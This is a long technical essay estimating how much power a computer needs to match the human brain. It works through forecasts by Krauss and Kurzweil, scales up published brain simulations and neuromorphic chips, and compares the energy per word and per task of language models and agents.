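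Hein and Baxter's actual design is for the 2050s and uses much less power. Its 100 tonnes of solar cells supply a kilowatt per kilogram, which gives the computer 100 megawatts. Running at 10^20 FLOP/s on that power requires 10^12 operations per joule, the same efficiency that Sharma assumes for AI chips in 2026. Hein and Baxter therefore expected this efficiency about 25 years too late, unless the probe's computer needs more precise numbers than AI chips normally use.

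### Krauss's ten terawatts

The physicist Lawrence Krauss (2015) made a much larger estimate in *What, Me Worry?*. He argued that, given how much power computers used at the time, a computer with the storage and processing capability of the human mind would need more than 10 terawatts (10,000 gigawatts), about half of humanity's total power use.

The brain uses about 10 watts, so the computer, at about 10^13 watts, would use 10^12 times as much. Closing that gap would take 40 doublings of efficiency, because 2^40 is about 10^12. Krauss estimated that efficiency doubles about every three years, so 40 doublings would take about 120 years. He added that each doubling needs a fairly radical change in technology, so 40 of them were extremely unlikely unless computers came to work in an essentially different way.

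The arithmetic is correct, and using 20 watts for the brain would remove only one of the 40 doublings. The 10-terawatt figure is the weak point, because Krauss didn't say what computing rate he assumed or how much energy he allowed for each operation.

Sandberg worked backwards from the power to the number of operations per second. At 25 nanojoules per operation, which he took to be the average across the world's computers, 10 terawatts would support 4 × 10^20 operations per second. With graphics processors at one nanojoule per operation, it would support 10^22. Both rates are above most estimates for the brain. The only comparable estimate he found was by the philosopher Paul Thagard, who argued that the brain's computing elements far outnumber its neurons and might even be individual proteins. This case led Sandberg to warn that an assumed operation count can produce any answer one wants.

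Sandberg's figure of 25 nanojoules per operation appears to be a mistake. In an earlier blog post, he had estimated that the world's computers performed 10^20 operations per second and used one petawatt-hour of electricity a year, out of a world total of 22 petawatt-hours. One petawatt-hour a year is 114 gigawatts, which gives 1.1 nanojoules per operation. He seems to have divided the world's entire electricity supply, rather than just the part computers used, by the number of operations.

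With the corrected figure, Krauss's 10 terawatts implies about 9 × 10^21 operations per second, so the error made Krauss's assumption look more moderate than it was. Erasing one bit at body temperature produces at least 3 × 10^-21 joules of heat, so a 20-watt brain can erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits per second. If each of Krauss's operations erased at least one bit, the brain couldn't perform that many per second. A detailed simulation could still need that many, since a simulation can take more steps than the process it imitates.

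Sandberg also checked estimates of the brain's computing speed against what computers could already do. By 2015, graphics processors could transcribe speech fairly well. If the brain ran at 10^22 FLOP/s, a processor running at 10^11 FLOP/s would have done this with a hundred-billionth of the brain's computing speed, which is hard to believe even though transcribing speech is a small part of what people do.

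The table repeats Krauss's calculation with other rates to show how much the result depends on the first step. It keeps his estimates of 10 watts for the brain and three years for the doubling time, and uses 1.1 nanojoules per operation.

| Operations per second | Power in 2015 | Doublings needed to reach 10 W | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 1.1 MW | 17 | 50 |
| 10^16 | 11 MW | 20 | 60 |
| 10^18 | 1.1 GW | 27 | 80 |
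| 10^22 | 11,000 GW | 40 | 120 |

Krauss's numbers match the last row almost exactly, so his argument applies to simulating the voltages and ion currents in every neuron, whether or not he intended that. It also starts from the average computer of 2015, and that average includes many old machines. Starting from the Titan X, which used 0.04 nanojoules per operation, would shorten every wait by about 14 years. Sandberg preferred a doubling time of 1.57 years, which would cut the waits nearly in half.

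The waiting times are also based on a computer that uses as little power as the brain. A computer that computes as fast as the brain but uses more power would be available sooner, and a machine that draws 10 kilowatts can run in an ordinary office building.

### Why 64-bit and 4-bit operations are different units

El Capitan's efficiency and Sharma's figure for AI chips differ by a factor of 17, and much of the difference comes from the length of the numbers used in the calculations. A 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant binary digits, or about 16 decimal digits. The 4-bit numbers on Nvidia's newest chips have two significant binary digits, and four bits can form only 16 different patterns.

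To multiply two numbers, a chip multiplies every significant digit of one by every significant digit of the other, as in long multiplication. Two 64-bit numbers with 53 significant binary digits each require 53 × 53 = 2,809 small products, while two 4-bit numbers with two each require four. The 4-bit circuit is therefore far smaller and charges far fewer wires. Fetching a 4-bit number from memory also moves a sixteenth as many bits. The overall saving is smaller than the count of products suggests, because the chip still adds up the results with longer numbers and uses energy for control circuits.

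A computer could do a 64-bit multiplication using 4-bit ones by splitting each number into 27 two-digit pieces. This would take about 700 multiplications, plus many additions. By this rough measure, 10^16 four-bit operations per second are equivalent to about 10^13 64-bit ones.

Sharma's rule is that halving the length of the numbers makes a chip two to four times as efficient. Going from 64 bits to 4 takes four halvings, so efficiency should rise by a factor of 16 to 256. But in his table, Nvidia's R200 at its 4-bit peak is 420 times as efficient as El Capitan. The difference is so large partly because El Capitan's figure was measured on a whole supercomputer, while the R200's is a manufacturer's peak that counts multiplications by zero that the chip skips. The table also shows the B200 becoming five times as efficient from 16 bits to 8, which is more than his rule allows and suggests that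 the 8-bit figure is too high.

Short numbers may be precise enough for much of what the brain does. Thomas Bartol and colleagues found that a synapse's strength can hold 4.7 bits, or about 26 distinguishable states, though Sharma cites them for roughly 4.7 states. A 5-bit number can represent 32 states, so storing the strength as a 64-bit number would waste most of its bits. Adding up thousands of inputs, or tracking small changes in a synapse during learning, may need longer numbers than storing its strength does.

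The column to use in the first table should depend on the row. The AI-chip column is reasonable for Kurzweil's 10^16, which covers only the brain's functions. Simulations of ion currents usually use 32-bit or 64-bit numbers because small errors build up over many steps, so El Capitan's column is safer for them. At El Capitan's efficiency, 10^22 operations per second would take 170 gigawatts, rather than the 10 gigawatts in the AI-chip column.

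### What $1,000 buys

Kurzweil's price forecast implies a limit on the computer's power use. At $80 per megawatt-hour, a gigawatt costs $80,000 an hour, so a $1,000 computer that drew a gigawatt would use $1,000 of electricity every 45 seconds. A personal computer also has to run from a wall socket. The blogger DJG, in *On the Weakness of Artificial Neural Networks*, describes a $1,500 desktop with a power supply of about 750 watts. To perform 10^16 calculations per second on 750 watts, a machine would need 1.3 × 10^13 operations per joule, 13 times Sharma's figure for real AI work in 2026.

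Kurzweil himself gave 2025 as a date for this machine, so the year is not only a confusion with his software forecast. In 2005 he extended a chart of past computer prices and predicted that personal computers would reach 10^16 calculations per second by 2025. He then moved the date up to around 2020 because he expected special-purpose chips and idle computers on the internet to provide cheaper computing. He gave Forbes only the earlier date, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Long Live AI* (2005). The 2025 date is a fairer test of a computer that someone can buy and plug in.

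Nvidia's RTX 5080 graphics card is an example of what the money buys. It went on sale in January 2025 for $999, not including the computer it needs to run in, although shops have often charged more. Its rated power is 360 watts. The table uses Nvidia's peak rates, so real programs would need more cards.

| Type of operation | Operations per second, one card | Cards needed for 10^16 | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
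| 64-bit | 8.8 × 10^11 | 11,400 | 4.1 MW |
| 32-bit | 5.6 × 10^13 | 178 | 64 kW |
| 16-bit | 1.1 × 10^14 | 89 | 32 kW |
| 4-bit | 9.0 × 10^14 | 11 | 4 kW |
| 4-bit, including skipped zeros | 1.8 × 10^15 | 6 | 2 kW |

Calculations based on the same card put the power of Kurzweil's machine between 2 kilowatts and 4 megawatts, depending on which row is used. The 64-bit row exaggerates the physical difference because Nvidia puts very few 64-bit circuits in gaming cards. Even without that row, the power varies by a factor of 32.

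Kurzweil assumed the simple calculations of a neural network, so the 4-bit rows are a fair test of his forecast. By that measure, $1,000 in 2025 bought between 9 and 18 percent of the rate he predicted. He was too optimistic by a factor of between 5 and 11, a small miss for a forecast made twenty years ahead. For 32-bit operations, his forecast was too high by a factor of nearly 180. If Carlsmith's 10^15 is the right figure for the brain, a single card comes close to it with ordinary 4-bit operations.

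More expensive hardware has passed Kurzweil's rate. Sharma lists the R200's peak as 5 × 10^16 4-bit operations per second, counting operations on zeros that the chip skips, at about 2 kilowatts. At the same efficiency, 10^16 operations per second would take about 400 watts, which a household socket could supply, but the chip costs far more than $1,000.

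## Estimating power by scaling up brain simulations

Instead of guessing how many operations a brain performs, an estimator can start from a brain simulation that somebody has already run, on a computer whose power consumption is known. Most simulations cover only part of a brain, run slower than life, or both, so the power has to be scaled up:

**power = power drawn × slowdown factor × (size of the brain / size of the model)**

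Suppose a computer draws 10 kilowatts while it simulates a thousandth of a brain at a fiftieth of natural speed. Simulating a whole brain in real time would then take 10 × 1,000 × 50 kilowatts, or 500 megawatts.

Both multiplications assume that power rises in proportion to computing rate. This is roughly right for a bigger model but underestimates the power a faster one needs. The results also depend on whether size is measured in neurons or synapses. About 70 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons lie outside the cortex, and most of those are small cells with few synapses, so scaling by neurons can give a result several times higher than scaling by synapses.

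### How much of a neuron to simulate

The simplest model in common use, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, treats the whole cell as one capacitor that slowly loses its charge:

**τ × dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R × I**

V is the cell's voltage, V_rest its resting value, I the current arriving from other neurons and R the membrane's resistance. The constant τ, typically about 10 milliseconds, sets how quickly the charge leaks away. When V reaches a threshold, the program records a spike and resets the voltage. After a short delay, it adds a little current to every neuron the spike reaches. Programs usually update each neuron's voltage every 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 times a second, whether or not the neuron fires.

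A branched model divides the cell into hundreds of segments, called compartments. Each has its own voltage and ion channels, and current flows between neighbouring compartments. This captures processing that happens in the branches before a signal reaches the cell body.

Other researchers instead track only the average activity of whole populations of neurons. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) defends this approach on the grounds that a large spiking model, even where feasible, is too slow to run repeatedly with different settings.

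Nobody knows what level of detail thinking requires. Xinhua's *Study finds individual human brain cells capable of complex computations* (2026) reports that Israeli and Dutch researchers found that single human neurons can perform more complex computations than those of other mammals. If so, a model built from mouse neurons may leave something out when scaled up to a human brain. But by Carlsmith's reasoning, a program could still reproduce a human neuron's signals without modeling its ion channels.

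### IBM's 12 gigawatts

In 2012 a team led by IBM simulated a network of 530 billion neurons and 1.37 × 10^14 synapses, about as many synapses as a human brain has (Wong, Preissl and colleagues, *10^14*, 2012). The simulation used all 96 racks of Sequoia, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory with 1.6 million processor cores. It ran 1,542 times slower than real time, so each test of 500 one-millisecond steps took about 13 minutes.

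Two years later, Modha (2014), one of the team, wrote in *One Giant Leap for the SyNAPSE Team, One Small Step for Mankind* that a hypothetical computer running the simulation in real time would need 12 gigawatts, compared with 20 watts for the brain. He didn't show the calculation, but multiplying Sequoia's power in the 2012 TOP500 list, 7.9 megawatts, by 1,542 gives 12.2 gigawatts. The vaguer "gigawatts" in IBM's book *Smart Machines* probably comes from the same run.

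The simulated network was much simpler than a brain. Each neuron had only about 256 synapses, while a human neuron has thousands, so the team matched the human brain's total number of synapses by simulating six times as many neurons as it has. The wiring followed a map of the connections between regions of a macaque's brain. Wong and colleagues were testing the design of a new chip, TrueNorth, and made clear that they had not built a realistic simulation of a human brain. Their funders had chosen the scale of the test because it resembles the brain's.

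Sequoia was also less efficient than newer supercomputers. It performed about 2 billion operations per joule on the HPL test, while El Capitan performs 61 billion. If the simulation gained as much from newer hardware as HPL did, the 12 gigawatts would shrink to about 400 megawatts. That assumption is generous, because a brain simulation spends much of its time fetching data and passing messages, which have improved less than arithmetic.

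### Stiefel and Coggan's 2.7 gigawatts

Klaus Stiefel and Jay Coggan started from a far more detailed model in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (2023). The Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to reconstruct a mouse brain in software, had simulated 10 million neurons of the cortex on a computer drawing 270 kilowatts. Simulating one second of brain activity took more than eight hours, about 30,000 times slower than real time.

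Stiefel and Coggan multiplied the power by 10 to reach a mouse brain of 10^8 neurons, and by another 1,000 to reach a human one. The result is 2.7 gigawatts. This figure doesn't include the slowdown factor, so a 2.7-gigawatt machine of this kind would need eight hours for every second of thought. Running it in real time would take 81,000 gigawatts, about four times humanity's total power use.

Their estimate also depends heavily on the choice of computer. They put the human-sized model at 14.6 × 10^18 FLOP/s. For Frontier, then the fastest supercomputer, they give 1.685 × 10^18 FLOP/s on 21 megawatts, or 80 billion operations per joule. At that efficiency, the model would need about 180 megawatts, a fifteenth of their figure. The Blue Brain Project's machine was rated at only 5.4 billion operations per joule by the same measure. These figures use the computers' rated speeds, and the simulation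 may have completed fewer operations, so 180 megawatts is only a rough correction. The model would also still run 30,000 times slower than real time, and running it in real time would take about 5,500 gigawatts.

Stiefel and Coggan call their estimate a lower bound because the model leaves out learning, direct electrical contacts between neurons and much of the cell's chemistry. The description is fair if the aim is a complete copy of the tissue. It holds for any machine as intelligent as a person only if, as they also claim, equal intelligence needs equal computation.

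### The Erasi equation

Stiefel and Coggan then estimate the power of an artificial superintelligence, a machine much more intelligent than people. They call their formula the Erasi equation, from "Energy Requirement for Artificial SuperIntelligence":

**power of the machine = brain power × f × G × s**

A human brain uses 12 watts. The inefficiency f is how many times more power a computer needs than a brain for the same computation. G is the number of people whose combined intelligence the machine must match, and s is the factor by which it must exceed them. The estimate uses s = 3 because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's.

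The paper's value for f is wrong. Dividing 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts gives 2.25 × 10^8, but the paper uses 9 × 10^8, which would be right for a 3-watt brain. It then multiplies this incorrect value by 30,000 to correct for the slowdown, so every later result is also four times too high.

| Quantity | As published | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Inefficiency before the slowdown | 9 × 10^8 | 2.25 × 10^8 |
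| Inefficiency in real time (f) | 2.7 × 10^13 | 6.75 × 10^12 |
| Power to exceed one person threefold | 9.7 × 10^14 W | 2.4 × 10^14 W |
| Power to exceed 8 billion people threefold | 7.8 × 10^24 W | 1.9 × 10^24 W |

The correction alone doesn't make the machine feasible. Even the smaller corrected result is 200 times the 1,200 gigawatts of generating capacity that Stiefel and Coggan give for the United States. The larger published result is about 2 percent of the sun's total power output.

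The assumptions matter more than the arithmetic. Setting G to 8 billion means treating humanity as one mind 8 billion times as capable as a person, although Stiefel and Coggan write that ten people working together don't produce ten times the output of one.

They also consider an emulation that reproduces the brain's function without its precise biology. They allow that it might be 1,000 times as efficient, but think this would only reduce the energy problem, not solve it. Yet dividing the published one-person result by 1,000 gives 970 gigawatts, and dividing the corrected result gives about 240, both below the American capacity they cite. Their own efficiency figure therefore contradicts their conclusion that any reasonable assumptions put the power needed orders of magnitude beyond a large industrial nation's capacity. Building such a machine would still be extremely expensive, but the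 equation doesn't show that it is out of reach.

### A mouse cortex on Fugaku

Detailed simulations have since become much faster. In November 2025, a team from Japan and the Allen Institute in Seattle presented a model of the whole mouse cortex, with nearly 10 million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions. Each neuron had hundreds of compartments. The supercomputer Fugaku took no more than 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity, according to GeekWire (2025). Anton Arkhipov, one of the researchers, said that even much smaller detailed simulations often run thousands of times slower than real time.

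The run used 145,728 of Fugaku's 158,976 nodes (its individual computers), according to *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). That share of the machine's 29.9 megawatts is about 27 megawatts. Scaled up to real-time speed, the mouse cortex simulation would need 880 megawatts, or roughly 100 watts per neuron. A living mouse's entire cortex uses a small fraction of one watt.

Scaling up to the human brain's 10^14 synapses gives 3,400 gigawatts, and scaling by neurons instead gives 8,400 gigawatts. For the same number of neurons, the Fugaku model needs about an eighth of the power of the Blue Brain Project's simulation. The two models include different biology, so better hardware and software may not explain all of the reduction.

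Arkhipov expects that a model of a macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, would fit on Fugaku, but this doesn't tell us how fast it would run. He also warned that being able to run a model doesn't make it complete or accurate.

### Simple neurons at human scale

With simple neurons, researchers can simulate far larger networks. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) ran networks of up to 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses on 1,024 GPUs of an Italian supercomputer. Reporting on this work, Futurism wrote that a team at Germany's Jülich Research Centre had "demonstrated" that the JUPITER supercomputer could run a network the size of the human cortex, with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. The JUPITER figure is a projection based on how much memory the larger network would need.

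A projection of memory use doesn't include a slowdown factor, so the formula can't be completed. Golosio and colleagues report one for a smaller model of 32 visual areas of the macaque cortex, with 4.1 million neurons and 24 billion synapses. It ran about 15 times slower than real time on 32 Nvidia V100 GPUs. If JUPITER ran the cortex-sized network at the same slowdown while drawing its full 15.8 megawatts, a real-time version would need about 240 megawatts.

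The macaque model can also be scaled up directly. If each GPU and its host computer drew 500 watts, which is a guess, the 32 machines drew 16 kilowatts in total. Multiplying that by 15 for speed and by about 4,100 for synapses gives 1 gigawatt for a whole human brain.

In the CerebroSim project, Feng and colleagues simulated a network with as many neurons as a human brain, 86 billion, connected by 100 trillion synapses. They used 18,432 of the 22,680 nodes of the LineShine supercomputer. TOP500 lists the whole machine at 42.2 megawatts, so those nodes would draw about 34 megawatts. The computing took roughly 2,900 seconds, so it used about 28 megawatt-hours, enough to run a human brain for nearly 160 years.

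Feng and colleagues don't state how many seconds of brain activity they simulated in that time, so the slowdown factor is unknown. If they simulated one second, a real-time version would need about 100 gigawatts. For ten seconds, the figure would be about 10 gigawatts, and for 100 seconds, about 1 gigawatt.

| Simulation | Neuron model | Power drawn | Slowdown factor | Human brain in real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
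| IBM on Sequoia | Simple | 7.9 MW | 1,542 | 12 GW |
| Blue Brain Project | Branched | 270 kW | 30,000 | 81,000 GW |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku | Branched | 27 MW | 32 | 3,400–8,400 GW |
| Macaque visual areas | Simple | 16 kW (rough) | 15 | 1 GW |
| Projected cortex on JUPITER | Simple | 15.8 MW | 15 (assumed) | 0.24 GW (cortex only) |
| CerebroSim on LineShine | Simple | 34 MW | Not stated | 1–100 GW (assumed times) |

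The power estimate depends far more on whether the simulated neurons are simple or branched than on which computer runs the simulation. Simulating the whole brain with branched neurons would take thousands of gigawatts, even at the speed of the Fugaku run.

Multiplying a simulation's power by its slowdown factor underestimates the power it would need to run in real time. When Feng and colleagues used CerebroSim to simulate half a brain on eight times as many nodes, it ran only about 5.7 times as fast, because the processors could no longer do all their communication while computing. Adding enough hardware to remove a slowdown of several hundred would face the same problem on a much larger scale.

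### What each synaptic event costs

Another way to scale up is to measure the energy a computer uses each time a spike arrives at a synapse, then multiply by the number of arrivals per second in a brain. This makes fast and slow simulations comparable, because a simulation that runs at twenty times real time also delivers twenty times as many spikes per second.

Senk, Kurth and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive community race*, collected such measurements for a standard model published in 2014. The model represents all the neurons and synapses under one square millimetre of cortex, on the order of 100,000 neurons and a billion synapses. It produces about 9.6 billion synaptic events in ten seconds of activity. They divided the energy drawn from the wall socket by the number of events to get the energy per synaptic event. The last column of the table multiplies some of their results by 10^14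 events per second, the middle of Carlsmith's range for the whole brain.

| Year | Hardware | Slowdown factor | Energy per event | Power for 10^14 events per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 12 Intel servers | 2.5 | 9.9 µJ | 990 MW |
| 2018 | Nvidia V100 | 1.8 | 0.47 µJ | 47 MW |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker 1 | 1 | 0.60 µJ | 60 MW |
| 2022 | One AMD server | 0.67 | 0.33 µJ | 33 MW |
| 2023 | Nvidia RTX 4090 | 0.27 | 0.074 µJ | 7.4 MW |
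| 2023 | neuroAIx, 35 reconfigurable chips | 0.05 | 0.048 µJ | 4.8 MW |

A slowdown factor below 1 means the simulation ran faster than real time. SpiNNaker 1 is a British machine designed to simulate neurons using many small processors, and neuroAIx uses chips whose circuits its designers can reconfigure for the task.

Senk and colleagues describe the fall in energy per event as two orders of magnitude. It fell from 9.9 to 0.048 microjoules, or about 200-fold. Much of the fall came from switching to graphics cards, which one team had already done by 2018. Compared with the best result of that year, energy per event fell tenfold in five years. Software also contributed. Between 2018 and 2019, the energy per event on SpiNNaker fell from 4.4 to 0.6 microjoules with the same type of chip.

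By this method, a human-sized network of simple neurons needs 4.8 megawatts. Scaling by cortical area provides a check. The neuroAIx result comes to 46 joules for each second of activity in one square millimetre of cortex, so the human cortex, which covers about 200,000 square millimetres, would need about 9 megawatts. The two estimates differ by a factor of two because they assume different numbers of synaptic events per second.

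Both are probably too low for a real machine. A patch this small fits on a single card or a few boards, while a whole brain would need many thousands of them, all exchanging spikes. That communication may greatly increase the power needed. The macaque model ran on the same kind of GPU as the 2018 result in the table, but its estimate of 1 gigawatt is about twenty times that result's 47 megawatts.

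Some of the fast versions also save memory by generating connections when they need them, or by giving a whole group of synapses the same strength. Neither method works if each synapse has to learn separately. Most of these programs also update every neuron at every time step, so part of the energy goes to updating silent neurons, and a quieter network would use more energy per event. The model's neurons fire two or three times a second on average, more than ten times Lennie's estimate for the human cortex.

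### Neuromorphic chips

A neuromorphic chip copies part of the brain's layout. It stores synapse strengths beside the circuits that use them, whereas an ordinary processor keeps its data in separate memory and fetches it for each calculation. Many of the chip's circuits also do work only when a spike arrives.

TrueNorth, which IBM announced in 2014, has a million neurons and 256 million synapses on one chip and draws 70 milliwatts. Modha gives its efficiency as 46 billion synaptic operations per joule, or 22 picojoules per operation. At that rate, 10^14 synaptic operations per second would take 2.2 kilowatts.

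The earlier run on Sequoia allows an unusually direct comparison between a simulation and a chip, because it simulated an array of TrueNorth cores. Modha writes that the simulator and the finished chip produce exactly the same spikes. The 2.08 billion simulated cores would fill about 509,000 chips, which would draw 36 kilowatts and run in real time.

Chips also need boards, power supplies and cooling. IBM planned a rack of 4,096 TrueNorth chips that would draw about 4 kilowatts, fourteen times as much as the chips alone. The whole network would take 124 of these racks and about 500 kilowatts. Computers like Sequoia would need 12 gigawatts, 24,000 times as much, to produce the same spikes. Nearly all of the 12 gigawatts would therefore be used to imitate one kind of machine on another.

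Neuromorphic hardware does not always use this little energy, and published estimates of its energy use can be misleading. Oh and Lee (2026), in *SpikeBill*, surveyed 17 papers on large AI models that use spikes. Thirteen of them estimated energy by multiplying the number of synaptic operations by about 0.9 picojoules, the energy of one addition on an old type of chip. None had measured a neuromorphic chip. The usual method leaves out the energy needed to read each synapse's strength from memory on the chip, which is about 26 times the energy of the addition. It also leaves out the power a chip draws while idle, which was 58 to 88 percent of the total in published measurements of Intel's Loihi 2.

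With their own simulator, Oh and Lee found that three of these models would use at least 10 to 26 times the published energy on chips like Loihi 2, and more probably 30 to 78 times. They had no chip measurements of their own, and when they tested their Loihi 2 settings on an audio program, the prediction was 11 to 22 times too low, so the true energy use could be higher still. A brain's 10^14 synaptic events per second would need more than 2 kilowatts with memory reads included, even without counting the power used for waiting and communication. The usual method leaves out the memory reads and gives only 90 watts, which makes a brain-like machine look almost finished.

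Makers of these chips are also looking for customers outside brain research. *Sparxity brings sparse computing to Jülich* (Peddie, 2026) describes a 656,640-core system based on SpiNNaker 2, the successor to the machine in the table. The system's maker is moving into running AI models.

### Why ordinary computers do this job badly

Supercomputers are good at long runs of arithmetic on data stored in order, but in a brain simulation each spike triggers small updates to thousands of neurons scattered across memory, with only a little arithmetic for each. CerebroSim sustained 24 × 10^15 FLOP/s, about 1 percent of the peak rate of the processors it used. It performed 7 × 10^8 operations per joule, compared with 5.2 × 10^10 for LineShine on HPL. The mouse cortex run reached an estimated 7.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s, or fewer than 3 × 10^8 operations per joule.

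The network has a similar problem. Messages in CerebroSim averaged 357 bytes, but supercomputer links need packets of several thousand bytes to reach full speed. Feng and colleagues calculate that such short messages would use only about 4 percent of a link's capacity. Their program therefore bundles messages and uses the delay between a spike's departure and arrival to send many of them early.

This inefficiency also affects estimates based on operation counts. The online report *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a human-scale simulation needs about 10^19 FLOP/s and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. Kurzweil gives the same processing rate for simulating every neuron and connection. That rate would take about 164 megawatts at El Capitan's HPL efficiency, or 14 gigawatts at CerebroSim's efficiency if all 10^19 have to be useful operations. The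 higher figure is the safer one for a simulation on today's supercomputers, but it is a poor guide to the power needed by a machine designed for the job.

### Why the simulated brains do not think

None of these simulations can hold a conversation or solve a problem, and more power wouldn't change that. The main thing they lack is the brain's actual wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 percent of the whole. CerebroSim uses brain scans to set the number of neurons in each region and how strongly the regions connect, but it draws the individual connections and their strengths at random, so the network contains nothing a person has learned.

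The networks can't learn it either. CerebroSim's synapses have fixed strengths because Feng and colleagues judged the biological evidence too thin to set learning rules for the whole brain. The Fugaku model also lacks learning, detailed sensory input, and the chemicals that adjust how whole regions respond. Researchers use these models to study the brain at rest and to compare healthy activity with the patterns seen in epilepsy.

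Researchers have mapped every connection in the much smaller brain of an adult fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons. Models built on that map have correctly predicted which circuits control feeding and grooming.

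## Measuring the energy AI systems use for human work

None of these brain simulations can do a person's job, but AI systems that don't copy the brain's biology already do parts of many jobs. The average power of a human-equivalent worker is the energy such a system uses on a job divided by the time a person would need to do it. For office work in 2026, that power is around 100 watts, though estimates range from about 10 to 1,100 watts.

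### Whether equal intelligence needs equal computation

In *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, Stiefel and Coggan argue that a machine can match human intelligence only by carrying out equally complex computations at the same rate. The Erasi equation depends on this principle. The two compare thinking to pulling a cart, which takes the same work over a given distance whether a car or an ox pulls it. They rule out "shortcuts" through clever programming, and they don't count success in narrow areas, such as finding a way through a maze or producing text, as matching human intelligence.

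Sandberg thinks it is a mistake to assume that a person and a machine need the same energy for the same mental task. He gives the example of adding a thousand numbers, which takes a person about an hour and a computer microseconds. The person's brain uses 72,000 joules in that hour. A 100-watt processor that finished in ten microseconds would use a thousandth of a joule.

The cart is a poor analogy because physics fixes the work needed to pull a cart against a given friction, but not the number of steps needed to reach an answer. Adding the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 one at a time takes 999,999 additions, while the formula n(n + 1)/2 takes three operations. But nobody has shown that similar savings exist for everything people do, so Sandberg's example doesn't settle the matter.

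Stiefel and Coggan would be wrong if a machine did a wide range of human work, including unfamiliar work, with far less computation than a brain uses. Their case would be stronger if AI systems kept failing at some kinds of work until the systems' computing rate approached that of a detailed brain simulation.

The rates differ enough to make this a clear test. A language model performs about two operations per token for each parameter it uses. A model that uses 100 billion parameters and writes 50 tokens a second therefore runs at 10^13 FLOP/s, a hundredth of Carlsmith's best guess for the brain. Stiefel and Coggan's brain model would need about 40 billion times as much to run in real time.

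### Energy per word

Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, compared people and language models by the energy they use per word. People talk at about 200 words a minute, and the brain uses 20 watts:

**20 joules per second ÷ 3.33 words per second = 6 joules per word**

A person would use 12 joules per word at 100 words a minute and 4 joules at 300. For the machines, he used published measurements of 12 language models on Nvidia chips and assumed two tokens per word. The models used significantly less energy per word than people.

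Those measurements cover only the GPUs, but a commercial service also has to power the host computers and cooling. Including these, *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of published energy estimates, puts a short chat answer at 0.34 watt-hours, or about 1,200 joules. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* gives 0.3 watt-hours, and *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* gives a median of 0.31.

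Bahi's short answer has 250 to 500 tokens. At two tokens per word, a large commercial model uses 5 to 10 joules per word, about as much as a person's brain uses while talking. English text usually needs closer to 1.3 tokens per word, which would lower the model's figure by about a third.

### Why the result depends on batching

A model with 32 billion 16-bit parameters takes up 64 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 must read all of that from memory for every token, which takes about 19 milliseconds. If the chip draws 500 watts during that time, it uses about 10 joules per token and about 19 per word. A chip serving one person this way uses three times as much energy per word as a brain.

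Batching spreads the cost. The chip reads each parameter once and uses it for many people's requests before fetching the next. Olin-Ammentorp gives a simple formula for b requests at once:

**energy per token = m + k / b**

Here k is the energy used to read the model, which the requests share, and m is the energy each request adds. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that going from 1 request to 64 on an H100 cut the energy per token by a factor of 43 to 47. If the factor is 45, the formula puts m at less than 1 percent of k. The 32-billion-parameter model would then use about 0.4 joules per word, a fourteenth of the brain's energy per word.

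Sharing a chip among users saves less energy when prompts are long. A model stores results for every earlier token in a conversation and reads them again for each new one, and users can't share these results when their conversations differ. *Exstill* (2026) measured a small model with about 16,000 tokens of context on Nvidia's B300 chip. Serving one user took almost 1 joule per token, and sharing the chip among sixteen users cut this only about threefold.

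Batching also saves little of the energy used to process prompts. In *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026), running 16 requests together cut the energy per token by a factor of 6.3 when each request had 512 tokens of context, but by a factor of only 1.17 when each had 4,000. Each reply was 10 tokens long, so most of the tokens were in the prompts.

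A brain handles one stream of thought, so it can't spread its energy use over 64 conversations, but it doesn't need to because its synapses store information where it is used. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that they hold 59 to 590 terabytes, while the largest of the 170 AI processors he surveyed holds 288 gigabytes. The machine's low energy per word is therefore accurate for a busy data centre but would be misleading for a robot that had to carry its own computer and run a single stream of thought.

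### From words to finished work

Energy per word is a poor measure of work. A person who takes four hours to write a 1,000-word report uses 288 joules of brain energy per word, nearly fifty times as much as when talking. Most of that energy goes to thinking, reading and rewriting.

AI systems similarly use energy for work that the user may not see. Reasoning models write a long series of intermediate tokens before they answer. Bahi estimates that a reasoning answer uses 4.7 watt-hours, with a range of 1.1 to 34, which is 14 times the estimate for a short chat answer. If the visible answer were as short as the chat answer, the model would use 70 to 140 joules per word. Nine of the ten estimates behind the 4.7 watt-hour figure come from one modelling study, so it is less reliable than the figure for chat.

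Energy per token can also fall while the total rises. In *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs*, lengthening replies from 10 to 512 tokens cut the energy per token from 7.46 to 0.72 joules but raised the total energy for the batch fivefold.

Agents use far more energy. An agent is a language model that works through a job in steps, running programs, reading the results and deciding what to do next. At every step it rereads the instructions, files and results so far. Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Reading Is Not Free*, analysed ten weeks of one engineer's work with Anthropic's Claude Code. Of 0.99 billion tokens, 94.8 percent were earlier material that the service had stored and the model read again, and only 0.4 percent were new text from the model.

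The estimate depends on how much energy this re-reading uses, which no provider has published. EcoLogits, a common estimating tool, leaves out the energy used to process input and gives about 10 kilowatt-hours for the ten weeks. Vartziotis and colleagues' method includes re-reading and gives about 250 kilowatt-hours, but they had checked it only on short requests without stored context, and the contexts here were hundreds of times longer.

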